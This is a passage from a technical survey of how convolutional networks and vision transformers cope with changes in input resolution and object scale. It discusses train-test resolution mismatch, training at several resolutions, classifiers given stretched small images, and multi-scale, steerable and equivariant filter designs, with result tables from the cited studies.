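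Touvron and colleagues saw a related effect when they increased the test size one pixel at a time. Accuracy fluctuated, dropping at each multiple of 32 and falling sharply just after 256. At 257 pixels, the padding is even and the final map gains an extra row and column. Even padding helped in the retraining experiment, but a network trained at 224 pixels may have adapted to uneven padding. Neither study tested this explanation. To avoid these fluctuations, Touvron and colleagues used only multiples of 32 in their main experiments.

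The three studies show that padding affects accuracy, but none of them separates its share of the loss at low resolution.

### Smaller gains for larger networks

EfficientNet is a family of convolutional networks in which the larger versions are trained on larger images. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) applied their fine-tuning method to it in a follow-up paper, also titled *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*. They checked the results on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs collected to match the original set. In the table, each pair gives the accuracy of the original network and then of the fine-tuned version at its new test size.

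| Network | Original size | New test size | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 224 | 320 | 77.6% → 79.3% | 65.5% → 67.8% |
| B4 | 380 | 512 | 83.3% → 84.0% | 72.9% → 73.9% |
| B7 | 600 | 632 | 85.2% → 85.3% | 76.1% → 75.8% |
| B8 | 672 | 800 | 85.5% → 85.7% | 76.1% → 75.9% |

The smallest network gained 1.7 points on ImageNet and 2.3 on the newer photographs in ImageNet-V2. The two largest gained at most 0.2 points on ImageNet and lost slightly on ImageNet-V2. Repeated training runs of the same network differ by about 0.1 points, so B7's gain on ImageNet could be due to chance.

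The mismatch in object size does not explain this decline by itself. The formula depends on the ratio of the two image sizes and on the range of crops, so the same procedure would produce an equally large mismatch at 224 and 672 pixels. Larger networks may tolerate differences in size better, or images 600 pixels wide may already contain most of the useful detail. EfficientNet increases network size and resolution together, so these results cannot distinguish the two explanations.

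### Training at several resolutions

Another approach is to vary the resolution during training, so that the earlier filters also learn from small images. In *Mix & Match*, Hoffer, Weinstein and colleagues (2019) chose a new image size at random for each training step. In one version, the sizes ranged from 96 to 256 pixels and averaged 144. Before testing at a given size, they recomputed the mean and variance for each batch normalisation layer on a few hundred batches of training images. This took a few seconds and changed no weights.

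A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 76.43% accuracy at 160 pixels, about the same as the 76.4% that an ordinary network reached at 224, and used half the computation. Another version, with an average training size of about 224 pixels, reached 79.27% when tested at 288.

Hoffer and colleagues found that recalibrating the normalisation lowered accuracy for networks trained at a single size, so they reported those results without it. For networks trained at mixed sizes, recalibration improved accuracy considerably at many resolutions. These results and the failed attempts by Touvron and colleagues to match statistics suggest that correcting the statistics helps only if the filters already produce useful features at the new resolution.

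In *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) used one set of filters at five resolutions but gave each resolution its own batch normalisation layers. During training, they resized one random crop from each photograph to all five resolutions. They also used a form of *distillation*, training the network's predictions at each resolution to match a weighted average of its predictions at all five, and its predictions at low resolutions to match those at higher ones.

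The table gives the results for ResNet-50. Its third column is for five separate networks, each trained and tested at one resolution.

| Test size | Trained at 224 only | Five separate networks | Shared filters | Shared filters with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 77.1% | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| 192 | 75.5% | 76.4% | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| 160 | 72.4% | 75.3% | 76.9% | 77.9% |
| 128 | 66.8% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 76.3% |
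| 96 | 54.9% | 70.7% | 70.2% | 72.7% |

Between 224 and 96 pixels, the ordinary network lost 22.2 points and the full version of the shared network lost 6.6. The five separate networks showed a similar difference of 6.4 points. Shared filters can therefore work about as well across this range as filters trained for each resolution. The extra normalisation layers account for less than 1% of the shared network's parameters. But in tests with MobileNetV2, a smaller network, separate normalisation scored 1.7 points higher than shared normalisation at 224 pixels and 2.3 points higher at 96.

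Without distillation, sharing the filters raised accuracy at 224 pixels but slightly lowered it at 96. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in object size between training and testing. Adding 96-pixel images to the training of a 224-pixel network makes the average training object smaller, and so closer in size to the objects in testing. Adding 224-pixel images to the training of a 96-pixel network has the opposite effect.

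They tested this explanation on ResNet-18 by excluding the smallest random crops, which raised the minimum crop area from 8% to 30% of the photograph. This reduced the mismatch between training and testing. If their explanation is right, a smaller mismatch should also reduce both the gain at high resolution and the loss at low resolution, and it did. This experiment supports the object-size explanation more directly than the accuracy curve does, because it changed the crops and kept the same set of resolutions.

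### Adapting to a resolution without becoming invariant

These methods adapt a network to a known input resolution but do not make it scale invariant. Fine-tuning produces a different final layer for each resolution, and Wang and colleagues' method selects a different set of normalisation layers, but neither widens the filters.

The predictions of Wang and colleagues' network still depend on resolution too. Their ResNet-18 with distillation classified 12.2% of the validation photographs correctly at 224 pixels but incorrectly at 96. Lost detail could account for many of these errors, but it cannot explain why the network classified 3.4% of photographs correctly at 96 pixels and incorrectly at 192. Both percentages would be zero for an invariant network.

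Wang and colleagues' method remained accurate at sizes between two training resolutions, where they interpolated between the two sets of normalisation values. Accuracy declined at sizes above the training range. Their ResNet-50 reached 79.3% at 224 pixels but 75.8% at 448, while Touvron and colleagues' network reached 78.4% at 448 after fine-tuning for that size.

Input resolution also does not reliably indicate how many pixels an object covers. A distant dog in a 224-pixel image may cover as many pixels as a nearby dog in a 96-pixel image, yet the network would process the two with different normalisation layers. Separate normalisation therefore addresses changes in resolution, but not changes in object size on a fixed canvas, because the network switches layers only when the input resolution changes.

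### How training recipes choose the two resolutions

A widely used recipe now trains networks at a lower resolution than it tests them. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the recipe for the ResNet-50 in TorchVision, the image library that accompanies PyTorch. The recipe trains the network on crops 176 pixels wide. For testing, it resizes the photograph's shorter side to 232 pixels and keeps the central 224. The previous recipe trained at 224 pixels and resized test photographs to 256.

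Reducing the training size raised accuracy by 0.16 points and made training 10% faster. It also raised the average ratio of an object's size in testing to its size in training from 0.81 to 1.03, by the formula of Touvron and colleagues, so the two sizes almost matched. The accuracy gain may have been small because smaller training images also lose detail, and PyTorch's developers found that reducing the size further lowered accuracy. Deeper networks typically lost 0.1 to 0.2 points from the change, so the developers treat it as optional.

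Resizing test photographs to 232 pixels instead of 256 added another 0.22 points. PyTorch attributes this gain to the same mismatch in size, but the formula gives a ratio of 0.93 after the change, which is no closer to one than before. A more likely reason is that the central crop now covers 97% of a square photograph's width instead of 88%, so the network receives more of the scene.

Even with the new recipe, ResNet-50 is more accurate when tested above 224 pixels. *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* (2025) used TorchVision's routine to train ResNet-50 at 64, 128, 160 and 176 pixels, and also found the highest accuracy at test sizes above the training size.

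Other recipes raise the resolution in a final stage of training. *UniConvNet* (2025), which introduces a family of convolutional networks, trains its large version on ImageNet-22K, a bigger collection of photographs. It then fine-tunes the network on the usual 1,000 classes at 384 pixels.

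## Small images stretched to the size a network expects

Touvron and colleagues fed small images to a network directly. In practice, software often enlarges a small image first, because many classifiers accept only one input size. A thumbnail 48 pixels wide might be enlarged to 224 pixels. Stretching restores the object's usual size in pixels and the usual size of the final feature map, but the enlarged image is blurry. An edge one pixel wide in the thumbnail becomes a gradual transition about five pixels wide.

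A classifier may fail on a small image blurred by enlargement, even when enough detail remains to identify the object, because training fitted its filters to sharp photographs. Further training on blurred images can remove this mismatch, but it cannot restore the lost detail.

### Three networks for the same small photographs

Singh and Davis (2017), in *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, used this difference to separate the two causes. They shrank ImageNet photographs to 48, 64, 80, 96 or 128 pixels square and compared three versions of ResNet-101:

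- The *sharp-trained* network learned from ordinary photographs at 224 pixels. In testing, it received the small photographs stretched to 224.
- The *small-input* network learned from the small photographs at their own size. For 48-pixel images, its first layer had three-by-three filters and a stride of one, where the usual design has seven-by-seven filters and a stride of two. For 96-pixel images, it had five-by-five filters and kept the stride of two.
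- The *fine-tuned* network was the sharp-trained one after further training on stretched photographs.

The sharp-trained network became less accurate as the original image became smaller. Singh and Davis compared all three networks at 48 and 96 pixels. At both sizes, the sharp-trained network did worst, the small-input network did significantly better, and the fine-tuned network did best. They plot the accuracies but don't state them in the text, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps.

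Let a be the sharp-trained network's accuracy on full-size photographs, b its accuracy on stretched ones, and c the fine-tuned network's accuracy on stretched ones. The total loss divides into

a − b = (c − b) + (a − c).

Both networks in the first bracket receive exactly the same pixels, so lost detail cannot explain the difference between them. The first bracket therefore measures mismatch. The second includes the effect of lost detail but probably overestimates it, because better training might raise c further. Objects have the same apparent size in the sharp and the stretched photographs, so the mismatch is in sharpness, not size.

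The comparison between the fine-tuned and small-input networks is harder to interpret. Singh and Davis conclude that filters learned from sharp photographs also help with blurred ones, and that enlarging an image is better than reducing the stride. But the fine-tuned network also samples the small photograph more densely. Its total stride of 32 pixels on the stretched image corresponds to about 7 pixels of a 48-pixel original, while the small-input network still has a total stride of 16 pixels after one stride of two is removed. Some of the fine-tuned network's advantage may come from this finer sampling, and some from its earlier training on photographs with more detail.

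Singh and Davis reduced the stride because they suspected that the first layers of an ImageNet network could erase most of a small object's signal. Sunkara and Luo (2022), in *No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling*, also blame strides and pooling for poor results on small images. The ranking fits this view, since stretching an image and reducing the stride both give the network more positions per original pixel.

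### Six bird classifiers at fourteen sizes

*What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (Nishikawa, 2026) quantifies the two causes in a study of birds of prey. Nishikawa trained networks to distinguish six species, using 12,519 images. The work is meant for wind farms, where a camera must identify a bird while it is still far from the turbines.

Nishikawa reduced every image to one of 14 sizes, from 16 to 224 pixels wide in steps of 16. In one test, a network trained at 224 pixels received the reduced image stretched back to 224. In the other, a separate network trained for each size received the reduced image unstretched. The study covered three convolutional networks and three vision transformers, with 30 training runs for each combination of network and size.

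For ResNet-50, most of the loss on very small images came from the mismatch:

| Image reduced to | Trained at 224, image stretched | Trained at the reduced size | Gain from retraining | Still missing compared with 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 23.9% | 71.7% | 47.8 points | 20.4 points |
| 32 pixels | 47.3% | 80.5% | 33.2 points | 11.6 points |

Guessing among six species would give about 17% accuracy, so the stretched 16-pixel images were almost useless to the network trained at 224 pixels. Yet they contained enough information for a retrained network to classify more than 70% correctly. With the usual strides, a ResNet-50 reduces a 16-pixel input to a single position in its last feature map. Strides evidently do not prevent a network from learning to classify tiny images, though they may discard useful detail.

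The retrained network also has smaller feature maps, and objects cover fewer pixels in its input, so Nishikawa treats the gain as a difference between two complete procedures rather than the effect of retraining alone. A network fine-tuned on the stretched images, as in Singh and Davis's experiment, would have been a closer comparison and might have recovered more.

The gain from retraining depended strongly on the type of network. The table gives it in percentage points.

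| Network | 16 pixels | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV4 | +38.0 | +33.5 | +18.0 | +2.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | +37.2 | +27.1 | +15.2 | +1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | +47.8 | +33.2 | +19.6 | +3.4 |
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | +25.4 | +3.3 | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| DINOv2-L (transformer) | +11.3 | −4.2 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
| DINOv3-L (transformer) | +7.0 | −10.7 | −5.8 | −0.9 |

The two DINO networks, pretrained on unlabelled images, did better on a stretched 32-pixel image than after retraining at 32 pixels. Nishikawa suggests that training on low-resolution images may damage what they had learned, but did not test this. Another possible reason is that these networks divide an image into patches 14 or 16 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel image yields only four patches, while a stretched one yields about 200 or more.

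DINOv2-L's results also show how much information the small images retain. They imply an accuracy of about 88% on stretched 32-pixel images, compared with 47% for ResNet-50. Both networks received images missing the same detail, so ResNet-50 must get most of its errors on these images by failing to use information that is present.

### Doubling the resolution or changing the network

Resolution mattered less at moderate sizes. ResNet-50 classified 89.8% of the birds correctly at 112 pixels and 92.1% at 224, a gain of 2.33 points (Nishikawa's 95% interval was 1.83 to 2.87). In matched training runs at 112 pixels, replacing ResNet-50 with DINOv2-L raised accuracy by 5.97 points (95% interval 5.11 to 6.80).

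These figures come from networks trained separately at each resolution, so they don't include the penalty for showing a network blurred images it wasn't trained on. A network trained at 224 pixels could therefore lose more than 2.33 points when given 112-pixel images. The 2.33 points reflect both the extra detail and the finer feature map.

Changing the network brought the larger gain but also slowed classification more. On the small computer intended for the wind farm, it multiplied the estimated classification time by 7.7, compared with 1.66 for doubling the resolution.

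Nishikawa also measured how small an image could get before accuracy fell more than 5 points below the same network's result at 224 pixels. With stretched images, the minimum was 128 pixels for ResNet-50 and 48 for DINOv2-L. Retraining lowered ResNet-50's minimum to 80. These thresholds apply to one set of six species, and some test images came from the same videos as training images. When Nishikawa split the data again so that no video appeared in both the training and test sets, accuracy fell by up to 1.7 points in the 16 configurations retested, but the direction of the retraining effects did not change.

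### An early test with shrunken queries

An older experiment seemed to show that convolutional networks handle changes of scale well. *A practical guide to CNNs and Fisher Vectors for image instance retrieval* (Chandrasekhar, Lin and colleagues, 2015) studied image retrieval, in which a system searches a database for other pictures of the object or scene in a query image. The system compared pictures by the features that a 16-layer VGG network computed for them.

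Chandrasekhar and colleagues took query images that were 640 pixels on the longer side, blurred them to prevent aliasing, and shrank them in six steps to one eighth of their original size. They left the database unchanged. With features from the network's first fully connected layer, retrieval became only slightly worse as the queries shrank to a quarter of their original size, but declined steeply below that.

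The network's input size explains much of this tolerance, as Chandrasekhar and colleagues recognised. Every query image was resized to 224 pixels on its shorter side before it entered the network. Halving a 640 by 480 pixel photograph leaves a shorter side of 240 pixels, so the network receives almost as much detail as it would from the original. At a quarter of the original size, the shorter side is 120 pixels and the software stretches it by a factor of 1.9. At an eighth, it is 60 pixels and the factor is 3.7. The experiment measured tolerance of blur, since objects were always returned to the same size before the network processed them.

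Fisher vectors, an older type of image description that summarises many local patches, lost accuracy faster. The decline was surprising for the version designed to find the same patches at any scale, and Chandrasekhar and colleagues attribute it to a patch detector that fails on very small images. But the comparison favoured the network, because the Fisher vectors used images with a longer side of 640 pixels. A query at a quarter of its size therefore had to be enlarged fourfold for the Fisher vectors, but less than twofold for the network.

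Computing each database picture's features at several reduced sizes, and keeping the largest value of each feature, recovered part of the loss without retraining. Retrieval improved for small queries and got only slightly worse for queries near the original size. The queries contained no more detail than before, so at least some of the loss came from comparing blurred pictures with sharp ones.

### Enlarging photographs without shrinking them first

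Even slightly enlarging a sharp photograph can lower accuracy, which suggests that unfamiliar blur is not the only problem. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Scaled Image on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, cut between 6 and 60 pixels from the width and height of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, then enlarged the remainder to the original size. Accuracy fell at every step for all six networks.

| Network | Unaltered | 6 pixels cut | 12 pixels cut | 30 pixels cut | 60 pixels cut |
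|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.83% | 84.60% | 83.94% | 81.61% | 74.97% |
| DenseNet | 82.14% | 80.91% | 80.53% | 78.54% | 72.31% |
| VGG19 | 82.51% | 81.08% | 80.38% | 77.55% | 69.46% |
| GoogLeNet | 75.87% | 75.04% | 74.69% | 72.69% | 66.33% |
| MobileNet | 80.70% | 79.39% | 78.97% | 76.71% | 69.75% |
| AlexNet | 71.59% | 70.51% | 70.06% | 67.09% | 58.62% |

Hu and Shi compare cropping and enlarging a photograph to moving the camera closer, and conclude that the networks are vulnerable to scaling. Lost detail is an unlikely cause, because the enlarged photographs usually have more pixels than the network's input can hold. But cropping also removes the edges of the scene. Cutting 60 pixels from both the width and the height of a 500 by 375 pixel photograph removes 26% of its area. The rest is then enlarged by 14% horizontally and 19% vertically, and this difference distorts shapes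 a little.

Size alone probably doesn't explain the 11-point drop in ResNet-50's accuracy that Hu and Shi observed. Touvron and colleagues' network became more accurate when they enlarged its input moderately without cropping out more of the scene. The missing edges may therefore account for much of the drop.

The smallest cut is more informative because it leaves about 97% of the photograph's area. It lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 points, roughly two to three times as much as the next cut of 6 pixels. Interpolation may itself lower accuracy, apart from the enlargement. Hu and Shi did not test photographs interpolated without a change of size, which would have settled this.

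The accuracies on unaltered photographs are also suspiciously high. ResNet-50's is given as 86%, but it normally reaches 76% to 77% on ImageNet's validation set. Hu and Shi describe the validation set as their baseline, but the figures would make more sense if many of the photographs came from the training set. The experiment shows that a modest crop and enlargement can change many predictions, but it is weak evidence about how much of the change is due to scale.

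### Distant objects, thumbnails and low-resolution cameras

A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels can contain objects from 20 to 2,000 pixels across, as Singh, Najibi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scale Normalized Image Pyramids with AutoFocus for Object Detection*. Reducing the photograph's width to 224 pixels to fit a classifier's fixed input size leaves a 200-pixel dog only 11 pixels wide. Cutting out the dog first and stretching that region to 224 pixels keeps nearly all the detail the camera recorded. The classifier's difficulty with the whole photograph comes from the resizing step, so a better camera would not help.

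Cropping requires knowing where the object is, so systems that search a whole scene often enlarge the whole image. Singh and colleagues cite results for RetinaNet, a network that locates and labels objects. It scored 37.8% on a standard detection measure when the image's shorter side was 800 pixels and 31.9% when it was 400, close to the photographs' original size. Enlargement adds no detail, so most of the 5.9-point difference must come from giving small objects more pixels and more positions in the feature maps.

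Enlarging a whole image makes its large objects too large. Singh and Davis trained several detectors and tested them on images enlarged to 1,400 by 2,000 pixels, scoring only objects that were originally less than 32 pixels across. Training at that resolution gave a score of 19.9%, barely above the 19.6% from training at 800 by 1,400. They suspected that oversized objects were interfering with training, but leaving out the medium and large objects lowered the score to 16.4%, because the network had fewer examples. Training at randomly chosen resolutions gave 19.5%. The best score, 21.4%, came from showing the network each image at several sizes and, at each size, training only on objects about as large as those in ordinary ImageNet training.

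When an image is a thumbnail or comes from a low-resolution camera, there is no sharper original to crop from. The bird study suggests that suitable training may recover much of the accuracy an ordinary convolutional network loses on tiny images. Singh and Davis's results favour fine-tuning on images shrunk and stretched in the same way as those the classifier will receive. For a large pretrained transformer, stretching the images without such training may be better.

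The number of pixels in a file can also overstate the detail it contains. With the telephoto camera Nishikawa assumes, a bird with a wingspan of 1.5 metres would cover about 143 pixels at a distance of one kilometre. Air turbulence would limit the image to about 62 distinguishable elements across the bird under moderate conditions, and to about 16 under strong turbulence. These figures are calculated from assumed conditions, not measured. They imply that an image can be as blurred as an enlargement even if no software has stretched it, and a network trained on sharp close-ups would face the same mismatch. Nishikawa's test images were photographs reduced by software, so the accuracy measured on them at 64 pixels may not carry over to real birds at that distance.

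## Networks with copies of each filter at several sizes

Resizing an image can make an object fit a network's filters, but someone has to choose the right size for each image. Applying every filter at several sizes removes the need for this choice. If networks fail on rescaled images partly because their filters have a fixed size, using several sizes should reduce the accuracy lost when objects grow or shrink.

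### One set of weights at several sizes

Let w be a learned filter, and let w_σ(x) = w(x/σ)/σ² be a copy of it σ times as wide. Dividing by σ² keeps the sum of the weights the same. The network learns only w and computes the copies from it, so the extra sizes add no learned parameters.

Write R(σ, x) = (f ∗ w_σ)(x) for the response of the copy of width σ at position x. For the image enlarged s times, the substitution that showed why a fixed filter fails now gives

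(fₛ ∗ w_σ)(x) = R(σ/s, x/s).

If the copy of width 1 responds strongly to a wheel, the copy of width 2 responds just as strongly when the wheel doubles in size. If the widths are 1, a, a² and so on, enlarging the image by a factor of a moves every response to the next wider copy and spreads the responses out across the image by the same factor.

When an object gets larger, the responses to it move to larger filters and spread out across the image. Taking the maximum over filter size σ at each position removes the first change and leaves a single map that only spreads out. Taking the maximum over positions as well gives a number that doesn't depend on the size of the object.

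The filter (−1, 2, −1) with a threshold of 1.5, which detected a bar one pixel wide but missed wider ones, shows how this works. In one dimension, a copy twice as wide uses each weight twice at half its value, giving (−½, −½, 1, 1, −½, −½). The table gives the peak response of three copies to bars of four widths.

| Width of bar | Original filter | Twice as wide | Three times as wide | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
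| 1 pixel | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 2 pixels | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 3 pixels | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 pixels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum is 2 for the first three bars, so the unit now detects all of them. Without the middle copy, the two-pixel bar would produce a maximum of only 1.33, which is below the threshold, so the copies' sizes must be close together. The six-pixel bar is too wide for any of the copies.

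The network can also resize the image and leave the filter alone. Setting s = 1/σ in the formula gives

(f ∗ w_σ)(x) = (f_{1/σ} ∗ w)(x/σ).

For continuous images, widening a filter is exactly equivalent to shrinking the image, applying the original filter, and enlarging the result. On a pixel grid, the two methods can give different results, because shrinking the image and enlarging the result each require interpolation, and the widened filter has to fit onto a few pixels.

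### Rescaled filters on CIFAR-10

*Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Network* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2014) used the first form. Its network has six columns, each an ordinary convolutional network. Three columns have filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide respectively, and the other three have mirror images of those filters. A fixed matrix computes each filter from the corresponding one in the five-pixel column, so training adjusts a single set of weights using the errors from all six columns.

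The researchers first checked that the copies behave as the formula requires. They doubled the width of 100 images and compared the resulting feature maps with enlarged versions of the original feature maps. With filters from an ordinary trained network, the two differed by 60% when the filters stayed five pixels wide, and by 9% when nine-pixel copies replaced them. When they halved the images instead, the difference fell from 85% to 16%.

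They also enlarged a picture of a dog step by step and recorded one feature's response in three columns. The column with three-pixel filters peaked first, then the five-pixel column, then the seven-pixel one, so the response did move to larger filters as the picture grew.

To measure accuracy, Xu and colleagues trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. For the rescaled test set, they cut out the central 28×28 or 24×24 pixels of each image, enlarged the cut-out to 32×32, and mixed the results with the original images. The table gives error rates. For the last two rows, they copied the filters of an ordinary network into the six columns, either halfway through training or at the end. When they copied the filters at the end, they froze them and retrained only the classifier.

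| Network | Original images | Rescaled set | Rise in points | Relative rise | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.33% | 24.82% | 7.5 | 43% | 1 |
| Six columns | 14.22% | 18.83% | 4.6 | 32% | 6 |
| Six columns, copied halfway | 14.71% | 20.10% | 5.4 | 37% | 3.5 |
| Six columns, copied and frozen | 16.06% | 23.24% | 7.2 | 45% | 1.015 |

The paper's 43% "performance drop" is the relative rise in the ordinary network's error, not a loss of 43 percentage points of accuracy. Rescaling also harmed the six-column network, but less. The extra columns alone don't explain its advantage, because a network with six independent columns overfitted and had an error of about 19% on the original images.

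The frozen version has filters at all the same sizes, but its error rose almost as much as the ordinary network's. The benefit therefore seems to require training the filters and their copies together.

Some of the gain on the original images may come from the mirrored columns, which have nothing to do with size. Xu and colleagues also noticed, when they looked through the errors, that cropping had removed parts of many objects. Changing the filter size cannot restore those parts.

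Despite its name, the network isn't scale invariant. It concatenates the features of all six columns and passes them to the classifier, instead of taking the maximum across columns. When an object gets larger, the response to it moves to a different column, and the classifier has separate weights for each column.

### Sizes that vary within one image

A photograph of a street can contain a near car and a distant one, so no single rescaling of the whole image suits both. Kanazawa, Sharma and Jacobs (2014) designed the layers in *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* for this case. Each layer resizes its input to several sizes, applies the same filters to all of them, resizes the responses to a common size, and keeps the maximum at each position. The maximum can therefore come from different sizes in different parts of the image.

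Their example is an image of two circles of different sizes. If a network runs separately at each scale and combines the results only at the end, a single circle filter detects the two circles in separate runs, so no intermediate layer receives both detections. If each layer instead takes the maximum over scales, the next layer receives both and can respond to the pair.

MNIST-scale is a set of handwritten digits scaled by random factors between 0.3 and 1 and surrounded by black. The network's error on it was 3.13%, compared with 3.48% for an ordinary network, and results varied by about 0.2 points between six splits of the data. In a second test, most training digits were close to one size and the test digits ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 times that size. The new layers reduced the error by 20% at the smallest size and 47% at the largest. The gain may be smaller for the smallest digits because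 they covered only about 8 by 8 pixels and were hard even for people to read.

Each digit image contains only one size, so these tests don't show an advantage for sizes that vary within an image. For a more suitable test, Ghosh and Gupta (2019) placed two digits side by side and shrank each one separately in *Scale Steerable Filters for Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*. They compared a spatial transformer, which estimates one transformation for the whole image and undoes it, with a network that takes the maximum over filter sizes.

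On the pairs, the spatial transformer had an error of 0.23%, compared with 0.09% for the network with several filter sizes. On single digits the two were about equal, at 1.97% and 1.91%, and on single items of clothing the spatial transformer was better, at 13.1% against 14.2%. These results support the claim that taking the maximum at each position helps when sizes vary within an image, although the digits differed in size by at most a factor of 1.4.

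### Filters made from a fixed set of patterns

Resizing a filter or an image requires interpolation, which adds errors and takes time. *Steerable* filters avoid it. Sosnovik and colleagues start with a fixed set of smooth patterns, given by the formula

ψ_σ(x, y) = (A/σ²) Hₙ(x/σ) Hₘ(y/σ) exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²),

where A is a constant, and Hₙ and Hₘ are Hermite polynomials, a standard series in which higher members have more oscillations. The exponential is a bell curve that fades to zero away from the centre. Different pairs of n and m give spots, edges, bars and finer patterns. (Gaussian derivative networks use closely related functions.)

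Because σ appears in the formula, software can compute each pattern directly at any width. It does so once before training, for every rung of the ladder. A filter is then a weighted sum of these patterns,

w_σ = Σ cᵢ ψᵢ,σ,

and the network learns only the weights cᵢ. Using the same cᵢ with the wider patterns gives the wider copy of the filter.

The first layer turns each feature into a stack of maps, one for each rung. Later layers receive such a stack, so they need a convolution over scale as well as position:

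g(σ, x) = Σ_τ (f(τ, ·) ∗ w_{σ,τ/σ})(x).

Here f(τ, ·) is the input map at rung τ, and g(σ, x) is the output at rung σ. The filter has width σ, and its weights depend on the two rungs only through their ratio τ/σ, just as the weights in ordinary convolution depend only on the difference between the input and output positions. If every input response moves up one rung, the output does too, because the ratios stay the same. In the simplest version, each output rung uses only the input rung of the same size. Near the end of the network, a maximum over rungs and positions gives invariance.

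Sosnovik and colleagues compared this design with earlier ones on MNIST-scale. Every network had between 494,000 and 497,000 parameters. They tested each network on images at the original size of 28 pixels and enlarged to 56, with and without training on randomly rescaled digits. The entries are error rates.

| Network | 28 pixels | 28 pixels, random rescaling | 56 pixels | 56 pixels, random rescaling |
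|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.56% | 1.96% | 2.02% | 1.60% |
| Xu and colleagues | 2.40% | 1.86% | 2.02% | 1.59% |
| Kanazawa and colleagues | 2.40% | 1.94% | 1.82% | 1.59% |
| Ghosh and Gupta | 2.32% | 2.10% | 1.84% | 1.76% |
| Steerable | 2.08% | 1.76% | 1.68% | 1.42% |

The steerable network did best in all four settings, but random rescaling improved the ordinary network at least as much as switching to the steerable design did. At 28 pixels, the ordinary network with random rescaling had an error of 1.96%, and the steerable network without it had 2.08%. Combining the two worked best, so each seems to contribute something the other doesn't. The training and test digits covered the same range of sizes, which is the most favourable case for random rescaling.

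### Results on small photographs

Sosnovik and colleagues also used STL-10, a small set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes. The baseline was WideResNet, a ResNet with more features in each layer. The steerable versions had filters at three sizes, and all the networks in the table had about 11 million parameters.

| Network | Error on STL-10 |
|---|---|
| WideResNet | 11.48% |
| Kanazawa and colleagues | 12.48% |
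| Xu and colleagues | 11.62% |
| Steerable, each rung separate | 10.83% |
| Steerable, with a maximum over rungs in several middle layers | 8.51% |
| Steerable, combining neighbouring rungs | 14.08% |

The best steerable network made about a quarter fewer errors than WideResNet. Sosnovik and colleagues attribute this to taking the maximum over scales in the middle layers, which gives the next layer information from every scale. They also attribute the poor result of Kanazawa and colleagues' design to its lack of equivariance. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because that design also takes a maximum over scales, in every layer. The difference could instead come from how often each network discards size information, or from errors in resizing the feature maps.

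The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from handling scale. Sosnovik and colleagues tested on photographs at their ordinary sizes and did not measure how accuracy changed when the photographs were rescaled. The training augmentation shifted, mirrored and partly covered the photographs but did not resize them, so random rescaling might have helped WideResNet too. A fixed set of smooth patterns may also help by itself. An earlier network, whose filters were built from cosine patterns without copies at several sizes, had an error of 9.55%.

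### Where exact equivariance breaks down

The formula for R assumes continuous images and an endless ladder, but a working network has pixels and a finite number of rungs. To measure the error this causes, Sosnovik and colleagues compared the features of a shrunken image with a shrunken copy of the original image's features. The *equivariance error* is the squared size of the difference divided by the squared size of the shrunken features. With random weights and separate rungs, the error was not much above 6% even after 50 layers, but it grew when they shrank the image by more than a factor of 16.

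Shrinking an image discards detail, so equivariance can hold in only one direction. A network can make the features of a shrunken image match a shrunken copy of the original's features, but it can't recover the original's features by enlarging those of the shrunken image.

The ladder of filter sizes has to stop somewhere, which causes a separate error. Sun and Blu (2023), in *Empowering Networks with Scale and Rotation Equivariance Using a Similarity Convolution*, contrast scaling with rotation, which returns to its starting point after a full turn. Shaska claims equivariance for a network with shared weights only "up to the ends of the ladder".

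When an object grows, its responses move to larger copies of the filter, and those already at the largest size are lost. A layer that combines neighbouring sizes uses zeros in place of the missing ones, much as ordinary layers use zeros around the border of an image. With only three sizes, as on STL-10, two of them lack a neighbour on one side. Sosnovik and colleagues blame this for the 14.08% error of their third version.

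Small filters are also hard to widen on a pixel grid. A filter three pixels wide should become 4.24 pixels wide when the image grows by a factor of √2, which whole pixels can't represent exactly. Sosnovik, Moskalev and Smeulders (2021) proved in *DISCO* that if a network shrinks an image and then applies a filter, an equivalent filter for the full-size image exists only when the shrink factor is a whole number.

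Non-integer scale factors cause a problem because a convolution on a grid is equivariant only to whole-pixel shifts. If a row of six pixels shrinks to four, moving the small row by one pixel corresponds to moving the large row by 1.5 pixels. If the row shrinks by a factor of two, a one-pixel move corresponds to a two-pixel move in the large row, so the problem doesn't arise.

When the factor is a whole number, the equivalent filter has the same weights with zeros between them. For a factor of two, (−1, 2, −1) becomes (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1). Azulay and Weiss used the same relation to analyse strides, but here it applies to shrinking the image. An earlier network by Daniel Worrall and Max Welling, which Sosnovik and colleagues included in their comparisons, spaces its weights this way but can only use factors such as 2, 4 and 8.

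DISCO adds filter sizes between those at whole-number scale factors. For a factor of √2, a numerical search before training finds the filter patterns that minimize equivariance error. Spacing the weights in these patterns farther apart then gives the patterns for 2√2, 4√2 and so on.

### Does a smaller equivariance error improve accuracy?

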